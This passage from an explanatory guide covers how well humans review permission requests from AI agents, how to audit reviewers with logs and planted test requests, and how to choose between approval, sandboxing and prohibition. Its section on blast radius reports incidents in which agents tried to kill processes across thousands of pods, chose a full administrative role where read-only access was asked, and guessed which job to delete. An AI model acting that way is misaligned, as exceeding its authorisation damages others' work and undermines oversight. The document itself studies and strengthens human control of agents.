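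The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment with people who encountered permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Their adherence to the warnings fell substantially, but much more slowly among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In a companion experiment over a working week, attention to warnings declined but recovered at least partly between days.

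Requests from a coding agent look much alike, with the same box and buttons around a different line of text, so reviewers could plausibly miss the one that matters because they have become habituated. Varying the requests' appearance might keep reviewers looking at them, but they may still not understand what a command will do.

Repetition doesn't wear people down in every setting, however. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.6 million software alerts over three and a half years. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest warned of drug interactions and allergies. The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians ignored alerts because they had too much to sort through or because they grew used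 to each alert over time.

The data fit the first explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Of six new reminders that the researchers could follow over time, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance and then a decline, and many patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

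Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial that did find a decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The data from Ancker's own study are observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have received less relevant ones. They were probably right to dismiss many of the alerts.

When a clinician had overridden the first instance of a reminder, later instances for the same patient were overridden 88% of the time, compared with 52% when the clinician had accepted the first. People seem to repeat their earlier answer when a question comes back. A coding agent that asks forty times to run the same test command encourages this habit, and its user may also approve the forty-first request out of habit when it contains something else.

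### When bad requests are rare

People are more likely to miss something they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, even though the targets were no harder to see.

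Experience offers limited protection against the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. Targets can be rarer at work than in most of these experiments. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

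When targets become rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, conclude sooner that nothing is there, and want more evidence before they report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that they sometimes press the key for "absent" so often that they start pressing it out of habit, before they have finished looking. The equivalent for someone reviewing an agent's requests is pressing "approve" before they have finished reading.

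Demanding more evidence is not always irrational. The standard theory of such decisions expresses the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the details of a request would be if it were bad than if it were harmless. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse when that ratio exceeds

threshold = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × (*R* ÷ *A*),

where *p* is prevalence, *R* is the cost of refusing a harmless request and *A* is the cost of approving a bad one. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half of the requests are bad and 99 when 1% are. But if approving a bad request costs a thousand times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold at 1% prevalence falls to about 0.1, and the reviewer should refuse even a request that looks somewhat more harmless than bad.

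Wrong refusals and wrong approvals often hurt different people. A developer who refuses a harmless command loses a minute and has to explain what she wants. If she approves a command that deletes the wrong branches, the whole team loses work. If she weighs only her own inconvenience, she will approve too much, however carefully she reads.

Rarity can't account for all of the failure in Anthropic's study. If an agent makes 10 bad requests in a month, the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment imply that a reviewer would miss about three if 1% of all requests were bad, and fewer than one if 50% were. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the reviewer would miss between eight and nine. Unlike people in a visual search experiment, who have nothing else to do, developers answer requests in the middle of other work. Yan's results can't be used to test the effect of rarity, because overreach made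 up between 39% and 70% of the requests in each of the three groups, far above the levels at which rarity is a problem.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, and this also produced more false alarms. An organisation that adds a second approver or a compulsory delay shouldn't assume that either will make rare bad requests easier to notice.

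### Long periods of review

Vigilance decline is the tendency to miss more the longer one keeps watch. It resembles habituation, but its main cause is time on the task rather than familiarity with a particular message, so redesigning the request might do little for a reviewer in the third hour of a shift.

The classic research needs some adapting before it applies to approval gates. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief and disappear whether or not anyone has noticed them. Radiologists examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on. A request at a gate also waits for an answer, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds hasn't yet missed anything, but she may if she answers before her attention returns.

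The closest measurement for agents is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. That fall could reflect time on the task, familiarity with the request box or a growing belief that every command would be safe, because all three increased together during the session. Separating their effects would require testers to answer the same number of requests over different lengths of time, and to see requests that differ in appearance. The cause matters to organisations because breaks should counter the effects of time on the task but would do little to change a belief that the agent never errs.

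### Accepting what the agent proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. It is likely to arise at an approval gate because the agent making each request has probably been right many times that day. The reviewer may think, often correctly, that the agent knows the code better than she does.

Clinicians responding to software warnings and reviewers at approval gates mostly chose the answer that let them continue working. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The warnings interrupted decisions they had already made, and overriding them let the work continue. At an approval gate, the work continues if the reviewer agrees, so choosing that answer meant trusting the software. Automation bias therefore shouldn't be understood as a general habit of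 obeying computers.

Reviewers can also accept too much even when they actively check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose code sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

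That study concerned finished work more than single requests, and its results don't prove that trust in the agent caused the misses, since a person can also choose the wrong test through inexperience. But it does show that activity is a weak sign of effective review. For example, a log might show that a reviewer opened a file before she approved a command. That would look reassuring even if the file had no bearing on whether the command was safe.

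### Habit and delivery pressure

Developers' accounts help explain why someone who knows how to review a command might choose not to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests.

Several interviewees described approving requests out of habit. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests, and also said there were too many to go through them all. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on their own behaviour. The survey also found that 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

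Others were short of time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another objected that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to make the work faster. These developers noticed the requests but weighed the delay against a risk that seemed remote, and a clearer warning might not change that judgement if the deadline stayed the same. Repeated approval may therefore be poor evidence of what a developer wants the agent to do, and Salerno and colleagues caution against using it to predict future permissions.

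Many practitioners pay more attention to requests that seem risky or unusual. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited time, and it should catch a command to wipe a disk. It works less well for bad actions that resemble routine ones, such as the one involving the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' scenario, because nothing about the request prompts a closer look.

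Reviewers sometimes relax deliberately. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in one. Testers in Anthropic's experiment worked in an environment built for the study, so some of them may have noticed the dangerous command and approved it because the agent couldn't reach anything valuable.

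Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The survey also relied on self-reports. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. In Anthropic's test, only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. The two groups differ, but the wide gap suggests that an organisation can't learn how often its reviewers catch dangerous requests by asking them how carefully they read.

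## How to test whether reviewers read what they approve

Reviewers can't reliably report how carefully they read, so an organisation has to look at what they do. The approval rate is the easiest figure to get, but it can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each answer the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which should be refused. The careful reviewer refuses nine of those 10 and nothing else, so she approves 99.1%. The careless one refuses one of the 10 and 29 harmless requests, so he approves 97%. Anyone who judged them by how often they refuse would think he was the more careful reviewer, and a target for refusals would only encourage more needless ones.

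Before an audit, the organisation should write down the catch rate it needs (the share of bad actions that reviewers reject), so that nobody can fit the standard to the result. If bad actions would cost $50,000 a month without review and the organisation can tolerate $10,000, reviewers need to catch 80% of them, provided they are about equally harmful. The organisation should start the audit with the approval log, which takes little effort to examine. It can then plant harmless test requests, and finally have colleagues re-examine a sample of past approvals.

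### What the approval log can show

The most useful log entry is the time between a request appearing on the reviewer's screen and the answer, which can be compared with the time needed to read the request. At four words a second, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds, so nobody who approved it after two seconds had read it all. But commands don't read like prose, and a familiar one may need only a glance. A better test is to time a few reviewers as they read typical requests and explain what each would do, with no queue waiting. If many approvals in the real log are faster than the fastest correct explanation, reviewers are either skipping the text or recognising requests by their general shape, which is how they miss changed details.

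A slow approval shows much less than a fast one, because the reviewer may have been answering email. Review time also has to be measured from when the request appears on the screen, not from when the agent submits it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's history, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. The pull requests had probably waited longer in a queue rather than been read more carefully, since reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their histories to 0.79 in the last.

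In the same study, Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests, but their logs can't confirm it. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, and approval of human-written ones in the same repositories fell, so neither easier work nor general leniency explains the rise. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment fewer per review, while those with steady rates commented as much as before. However, the study didn't measure the code's quality, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. The drop in comments also adds less evidence than it seems to, since a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on.

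Many gates show a summary, and reviewers must click to see the full command, the changed lines or the list of recipients. If only those details would reveal the danger, a reviewer who approved without opening them can't have made an informed decision, though opening them doesn't prove that the decision was informed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, on the grounds that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.

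Review time and refusals should also rise with risk. To check this, someone sorts the logged requests by how much damage each action could do, without looking at the reviewers' answers, and then compares review times and refusal rates for requests of similar length. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a command that lists files and four on one that deletes a database table is probably not reading the commands. If time does rise with risk, reviewers are at least noticing obvious signs such as the word "delete", but they may still miss a bad action that looks routine.

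Edits are the best evidence that reviewers read what they approve. A reviewer who narrows a deletion pattern before approving it has read the pattern. A lack of edits is weak evidence of inattention if reviewers can only approve or refuse, or if the agent's proposals rarely need correcting.

The last comparison is between the start and end of a shift. If approvals of the same kind of request get faster through the day, the reviewer may be tiring or may be getting better at the job. Skill should last overnight, so a reviewer who starts slowly and speeds up every day is more likely to be losing attention. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals from one person. Such a run doesn't prove inattention, because if 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of them and refuses nothing else has a 16% chance of approving 200 requests in a row.

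Nobody has established which values of these measures separate careful review from careless review. Hsu and colleagues, who propose using approval times, edits and rejections to classify agents, say the thresholds still need testing in the field. Mitchell and colleagues say that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to any measure that becomes a target. A reviewer who learns that two-second approvals trigger a warning can wait ten seconds and then approve without reading. The log is therefore best used to choose where to look more closely. Measuring the catch rate requires requests whose correct answer is already known.

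### Projected threats in airport screening

A seeded test places a harmless imitation of a bad request among real ones and records whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic's study gave each of its 1,053 testers one such imitation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives two precedents: nuclear reactor operators face simulated abnormal events when they requalify, and programmers plant faults in software to see whether their tests find them.

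Airport baggage screening is the closest equivalent to a busy approval gate. Many countries require threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately shows that it was fictional. Real weapons are so rare in passengers' bags that, without this system, screeners would get almost no feedback on whether they can spot one. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

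In a study at a European airport, screeners caught 88% of projected threats, and earlier studies had found about 80% or 90%. These rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but airport screeners have trained for the task, do little else while on duty, and know that fictional threats will keep appearing. Still, the rates show that people can catch most planted threats among mostly harmless items when an organisation designs the job around catching them.

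However, the scores may overstate the screeners' skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images, and they judged 34% to be flawed. Some threats were in impossible positions, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, and others were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The flaws affected 65% of images showing loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those showing a bag. A screener can catch a badly placed gun by recognising the software's mistake, which won't help with a real one. The raters had an hour's instruction in what to look for, so they may have noticed more flaws than they would at work. The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose.

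A score on planted threats still doesn't measure performance against real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different source and isn't directly comparable with the projection scores, but the gap between them is a reason for caution.

### Building the test requests

A convincing seed is usually a real request with one detail changed. The command might point at the live database instead of the test copy, the recipient might be an outside address instead of a colleague's, or a deletion pattern might also match branches with unmerged work. Requests that reviewers refused in the past can also be reused as seeds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, suggests replaying near misses.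 The seed should have the same layout and style of explanation as the agent's real requests, and arrive when the agent could plausibly have made it.

The harmful requests planted to test reviewers need to include subtle ones as well as obvious ones, and to cover each kind of harm that approval is meant to prevent. Reviewers who catch most commands that wipe disks may still miss a payment to the wrong account.

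Two colleagues should check each seed without time pressure, seeing only what the reviewer will see, and agree that it deserves refusal. If they can't tell, the seed tests whether the screen shows enough information, not whether the reviewer reads it. The request to send an auditor a file that secretly held raw invoice rows would fail this check. It also helps to mix the seeds with real requests and ask people from another team to pick out the fakes. If they do better than guessing, the seeds need more work, because reviewers may also recognize them as fakes, as with the gun on the purse.

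If the gate displays a risk label from an automated reviewer, some seeds should carry a mistaken "low risk" label, because a test in which the automated reviewer is always right can't measure how much people contribute when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes a hypothetical organisation that detects 91.1% of errors with its automated checker and 50.0% without it.

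Approving a seed must execute nothing. The safest design creates the seed inside the gate's own code, with no tool call behind it. The record holds only some text and an identifier, and pressing "approve" writes a line to the test log. A live command that depends on a later filter to stop it is one software fault away from a real accident. A few less obvious precautions matter as well:

- Insert the seed as an extra request, and don't change the text of a real one. Anthropic changed the displayed text, which was harmless in a practice environment. On a live system, approving the altered text would release the original action, which the reviewer never saw.
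- Use plausible names for servers, accounts and files that don't exist, in case a reviewer copies the command and runs it by hand.
- Make sure "don't ask again" has no effect on a seed, or the test could create a real allow rule.
- Keep the answer from the agent, which would otherwise receive a refusal for something it never proposed.
- Warn whoever handles incidents that day, so that a reviewer who raises the alarm doesn't set off a full response.

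Someone should then approve every seed in a separate copy of the system and confirm that no command or message leaves it.

### What to tell reviewers

Reviewers should know that seeded tests take place, why, and who sees the results, but not when the next one is due. The gate should identify each seed as soon as the reviewer answers, as airport systems do. Reviewers who know about the programme will probably be more careful, so the measured catch rate is likely to be somewhat inflated. Keeping the programme secret would avoid this only until somebody noticed, and the discovery would reduce trust somewhat. Reviewers may suspect that a real bad request is a test, but this does little damage because they should refuse it either way.

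Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections against using the results to punish reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed seed with a break, a change of task or retraining. This restraint is also practical, because a reviewer who fears punishment for a miss can protect himself by refusing everything unusual, which raises his catch rate but stops useful work.

The audit should therefore count refusals of harmless requests as well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* combines the two in a standard measure of how well someone tells bad items from harmless ones:

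*d′* = *z*(share of bad requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who refuses 60% of seeds and 2% of harmless requests scores 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3. One who refuses 80% of seeds and 30% of harmless requests scores 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. He catches more, but mainly because he refuses more of everything.

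### How many seeds, and how often

Small tests measure a reviewer's catch rate imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 3 seeds out of 20, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 38%. With 15 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to between 9% and 24%. Small tests are also poor at detecting improvement. If the reviewer catches 7 of 20 after a redesign, a difference that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the true catch rate had not changed.

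A reviewer who catches every seed may still miss other bad requests. Someone who misses one bad request in ten has a 4% chance of catching 30 seeds out of 30 (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score on 30 seeds doesn't quite rule out a miss rate near 10%. After *n* seeds without a miss, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 seeds without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

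Suppose a reviewer answers 40 requests a day and one request in 100 is a seed. She sees two seeds in a five-day week, so she needs 15 weeks to see 30. Ten such reviewers together see 30 in a week and a half, so an organisation can measure its gate as a whole much sooner than it can measure each reviewer. Individual results are still worth collecting, because the combined result doesn't show how reviewers differ. If ten people see ten seeds each and together catch 14, the catches may be spread across all of them, or one person who reads everything may have caught ten. Seeds should arrive at random times throughout shifts, because reviewers would soon learn a schedule.

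Adding seeds faster would shorten the wait, but it can also improve the performance the test is meant to measure, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, adding 20 seeds raises the proportion that deserve refusal from 1% to 2.9%, and adding 100 raises it to 10%.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* shows this happening in experiments. Students searched for a letter T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 250 ordinary displays with 50 extra ones that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments showed that the improvement came from a belief that targets were more common, not from the feedback, and that searchers improved mainly at finding targets that resembled the extra ones. Eye tracking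 showed that their attention had shifted towards the features of those targets, but they inspected no more items than before.

If reviewers of agents respond in the same way, seeding only file deletions will make them better at noticing deletions but do little to help them catch misdirected payments. The extra displays raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%, so one seed in 100 requests should have a much weaker effect. Even so, a catch rate measured with seeds applies to a gate that has them, and reviewers may catch less if the organisation stops seeding after a good result. Seeds also don't replace other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

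### Reviewing a sample of past approvals again

Seeds test reviewers only on the kinds of bad action that somebody thought to imitate. Colleagues who had no part in the original decisions should also re-examine real requests to find out which bad actions reviewers approved. Reid and colleagues recommend taking enough time and resources to establish the right answer for past cases, then comparing it with what reviewers decided under a normal load.

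The re-reviewers should see the context as it stood at the time, but not the original decision or what happened afterwards. Anyone who knows that a command deleted the wrong branches will find the danger obvious. Mixing refused requests with approved ones hides the original decisions. For each bad approval, the re-reviewers should also note whether the original screen showed enough to reveal the problem, because the remedy depends on that.

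Re-review can estimate the catch rate on real bad actions, though usually only roughly. Suppose a month's log holds 980 approvals and 20 refusals. Colleagues check all 20 refusals and find that 6 were of bad requests. They then check a random 200 of the approvals and find 2 bad ones. Scaled up to all 980, that implies about 10 bad approvals, so reviewers caught about 6 of 16 bad requests, or 38%. But the sample could easily have included more or fewer bad approvals by chance. The 95% interval for the total runs from 2 to about 33 bad approvals, which puts the catch rate somewhere between 15% and 75%.

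When bad approvals are rare, a random sample of 200 will often contain none. More of the sample can come from high-risk requests, where missing a bad approval matters most, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

Some harm is only visible across several steps, so Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a completed piece of work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation can record their accuracy, time taken and confidence. Reviewers who can't explain a finished job when they have time to study it were probably not following it while they approved its steps.

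### Repair, remove or reclassify

The organisation has to compare the lower end of the interval with the catch rate it wrote down at the start. If it required 80%, catching 18 of 20 seeds isn't yet enough, because the interval around that 90% runs from 68% to 99%. Catching 30 of 30 is enough for the kinds of request that the seeds imitated.

| What the audit finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval meets the requirement, and re-review turns up few bad approvals | Keep the gate and continue seeding at a low rate |
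| Reviewers miss seeds that unhurried colleagues catch from the same screen | Repair the working conditions: fewer requests, more time or different reviewers; then test again |
| Reviewers catch seeds early in a shift and miss them later | Repair the schedule with shorter turns at the gate; then test again |
| Re-review finds bad approvals that nobody could have recognised from the screen | Repair the requests so that they show what was missing; then test again |
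| Re-review of a large sample finds almost no bad actions, and the worst that could happen is cheap to undo | Remove the gate for those actions and write down the limits that replace it |
| The catch rate stays too low after repairs, and enforced limits keep the possible loss tolerable | Reclassify the agent as autonomous and stop counting approvals as a safeguard |
| The catch rate stays too low after repairs, and no such limits exist | Reclassify the agent as autonomous and suspend its riskier actions until limits are in place |
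| There are too few seeds to tell | Continue testing, and plan for the lower end of the interval |

Removing an approval step requires more evidence than a log that shows no problems. If colleagues re-examine 300 approvals and find nothing wrong, as many as 1% of all approvals could still be bad. That rate may be acceptable for edits to draft documents, but it isn't for payments.

If reviewers miss most seeds, the organisation should set limits on the agent and correct its description of it straight away, because repairs can take months and the agent has the freedom that the test revealed until they are finished. The organisation should restore the old classification only if a later test supports it. Good results also go out of date quickly. In Hsu and colleagues' sample profile of a coding agent that needs human approval to merge its work, the claim of reliability expires after one month,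 or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change materially.

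## Choosing which actions wait for a person and what checks the rest

An organisation that knows roughly how often its reviewers catch bad actions can work out which actions are worth reviewing. Individual users can't easily do this in advance (participants in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" when they could write their own rules), so whoever is responsible for the agent should do it.

### Sorting an agent's actions

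Whether an action should wait for a person's approval depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it, how much damage it could do, whether it reaches beyond the organisation's own systems, and how clearly the user authorised it.

Some actions can be undone in seconds, while others require legal work to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* places drafts, pending records and editable fields one level below payments, final submissions and changes to authoritative records, which may take a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. It helps to ask who would undo the action, how long that would take, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time. For example, a backup that the company keeps for 30 days is no help if nobody notices that a file is missing until the sixth week.

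The same command can also be harmless one hour and destructive the next. In git, the version-control system most developers use, a single command resets a working folder to its last saved version. This destroys nothing if the developer has just saved her work in git, but may destroy a day's work if she hasn't. Anthropic has Claude Code check for unsaved changes before such a command and pass the result to the automated reviewer.

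An action's blast radius should include everything it could affect if the agent has misunderstood something. In one long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A command that picks its targets by pattern or label should be rated as if it will affect everything that could match. Another of the company's agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Granting a role takes one short command, but its blast radius is everything the role's holder could later do.

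An organisation needs help from people outside it to put right a mistaken email, payment or public post. Whether a command is internal or external can depend on its destination. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one could be a leak. Messages also affect relationships. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who lets an automated reviewer handle nearly all of his agent's work but configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails.

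Reversibility, blast radius and destination mostly determine how much harm a mistake does, while unclear authorisation makes a mistake more likely. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked to cancel a job but hadn't said which one, and the one the agent chose could have belonged to someone else.

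A good test is whether the reviewer can point to the words that asked for this action on this target. Anthropic applies a strict version in Claude Code. If the automated reviewer has blocked a force push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, the user has to name the branch to clear the block. Saying "you can force-push" isn't enough. When it's unclear whether the action was authorised, the request should go to the person who gave the instruction, because a colleague on a rota can only guess what the instruction meant.

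The table applies these properties to some actions of an office or coding agent. The last column gives a sensible starting point, which the arithmetic below may change.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | Leaves the organisation? | Authorisation | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Nothing to undo | None | No | Implied by the task | Run |
| Edit a file under version control | Yes, in seconds | One project | No | Implied by the task | Run and review later |
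| Run the project's usual tests | Usually | One project | No | Implied by the task | Narrow allow rule |
| Run an unfamiliar script | Unknown | Everything the agent can reach | Possibly | Often unclear | Sandbox |
| Delete shared files that the user described but didn't name | Only from backups | Several teams | No | Unclear | Ask the user |
| Send a customer a price quotation | No | One customer | Yes | Clear or unclear | Ask |
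| Send passwords or keys to an outside address | No | The whole organisation | Yes | None | Prohibit |

### When asking a person pays

The properties can conflict. A routine confirmation email is irreversible and external, but does little harm if it is wrong. To weigh the properties together, an organisation can estimate how much harm an approval request would prevent and compare that with the reviewer's time and attention it would take.

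As before, *p* is the chance that an action is bad and *L* is the loss if a bad one runs. Here, *d* is the reviewer's catch rate on this particular kind of action, which may differ greatly from her overall catch rate. A request cuts the expected loss, *p* × *L*, by the fraction *d*, so an organisation should ask a person when

*p* × *L* × *d* > cost of review.

Suppose a review takes two minutes of someone's time at $90 an hour, so it costs $3, and the reviewer catches 60% of bad actions. If an agent is about to change a configuration file, with a 0.1% chance of an error that would cost $200, a review saves an average of 0.001 × $200 × 0.6 = $0.12. That is less than the review costs, so the organisation shouldn't require one. If the agent is about to change the live customer database, with a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, a review saves an average of 0.01 × $50,000 × 0.6 = $300, a hundred times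 its cost.

Now suppose the reviewer is tired, or can't read database commands, and catches only 5% of bad changes.

| Action | Reviewer's catch rate | Expected loss without asking | Saved by asking | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | 60% | $0.20 | $0.12 | $0.08 |
| Live database | 60% | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| Live database | 5% | $500 | $25 | $475 |

Asking is still worthwhile in the last row, because a $3 review reduces the expected loss by $25. But $475 of the $500 expected loss remains, so the action needs another safeguard. The rule determines only whether a review is worth its cost. The organisation has to decide separately how much expected loss it will accept before letting an action run.

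Dividing both sides by *d* gives the smallest expected loss that justifies a request. For a $3 review, that loss is $5 when the reviewer catches 60% and $60 when she catches 5%. An organisation with poor reviewers should therefore ask them about fewer actions and protect the rest in other ways. Managers who learn that a gate is failing may be tempted to add more requests instead.

Other safeguards can change whether a request is worthwhile. If the agent can work only on a small part of the database at a time, so that no mistake costs more than $1,000, the expected loss falls from $500 to $10. Asking a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes then saves $6, which barely justifies the request, while asking one who catches 5% saves $0.50, which doesn't. It therefore makes sense to set the technical limits before calculating the value of a request.

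Nobody knows *p* or *L* exactly, but rough guesses are often enough to decide whether to request approval. The expected loss from the configuration change would have to be 25 times higher to justify a request. A request to the better reviewer about the database would be justified unless the estimate were more than a hundred times too high. Careful estimates matter mainly for actions near the threshold. The classes of action also have to be narrow, because a single value of *p* for "shell commands" would average a command that lists files with one that deletes them, and give the wrong answer for both.

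The $3 leaves out the attention a request takes from other requests, the delay to the agent and the cost of wrongly refusing good work, so the real threshold is somewhat higher. The rule's most serious problem is with rare disasters. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of only $100, but a company that couldn't survive the loss shouldn't treat it like a $100 expense. For such actions, the organisation should cap the possible loss or forbid the action, however small the expected loss. Money is also a poor measure of an injury or a breach of someone's privacy. *L* should include losses to customers and colleagues as well as the organisation's own.

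### Forbidding an action or confining the agent

Prohibition fits actions that the agent's job never requires and those whose worst outcome nobody could accept. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything inside it. Some of the strictest prohibitions move the decision outside the agent's session. Anthropic lists sending code or secrets to outside parties among the actions its automated reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

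The organisation can also remove the tool or the credential, which is more reliable than a rule about the text of a command. If the agent needs part of a tool, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* recommends "tool fencing", in which the tool's own code rejects targets or values outside a permitted range, whatever the reason for the call. If a prohibited action is occasionally justified, a person has to do it by hand.

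A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's programs can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a version in which the user lists the permitted folders and network hosts, and commands run within those limits with fewer requests. If the agent tries to reach something else, the user can allow or refuse it. Sandboxes suit work that is unpredictable but local, such as running a program the agent has just written. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%.

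The same article explains why, for people without technical training, a boundary can be better than a request for approval. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has users who can't be expected to judge a command that searches for files and deletes them. They would catch almost none of the harmful commands, so asking them would prevent almost no harm. Anthropic instead confined the agent's code to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen.

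A sandbox takes work to configure, and it doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent with permission to edit a folder can still ruin that folder. A sandbox also doesn't help much when the agent's job is to act outside it, such as by answering customers' emails. Every exception also allows more than it may appear to. Anthropic advises treating access to a web domain as permission to use every function available there.

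Requests at the sandbox boundary should be rare enough for a person to read each one carefully. For actions that would break the isolation, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends fresh approval every time and rejects the common practice of letting one approval cover later attempts. That rule makes sense for new network connections, since each could send data to a different place, but it would work poorly for a test command that runs forty times a day.

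### Allowing routine actions and checking afterwards

Allow rules are for repetitive, harmless commands. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends tying each rule to a specific command, resource or form of input, making it easy to revoke, and excluding high-risk actions or requiring someone to confirm them again periodically. A rule that allows one named test command meets this standard, but one that allows any Python program doesn't. AWS points out that with an allow rule, a person makes her judgement when she writes the rule instead of when the agent acts. One careful decision then replaces hundreds of hurried ones, but nobody looks again if circumstances change. For example, a rule for a test command also covers whatever someone later adds to the tests.

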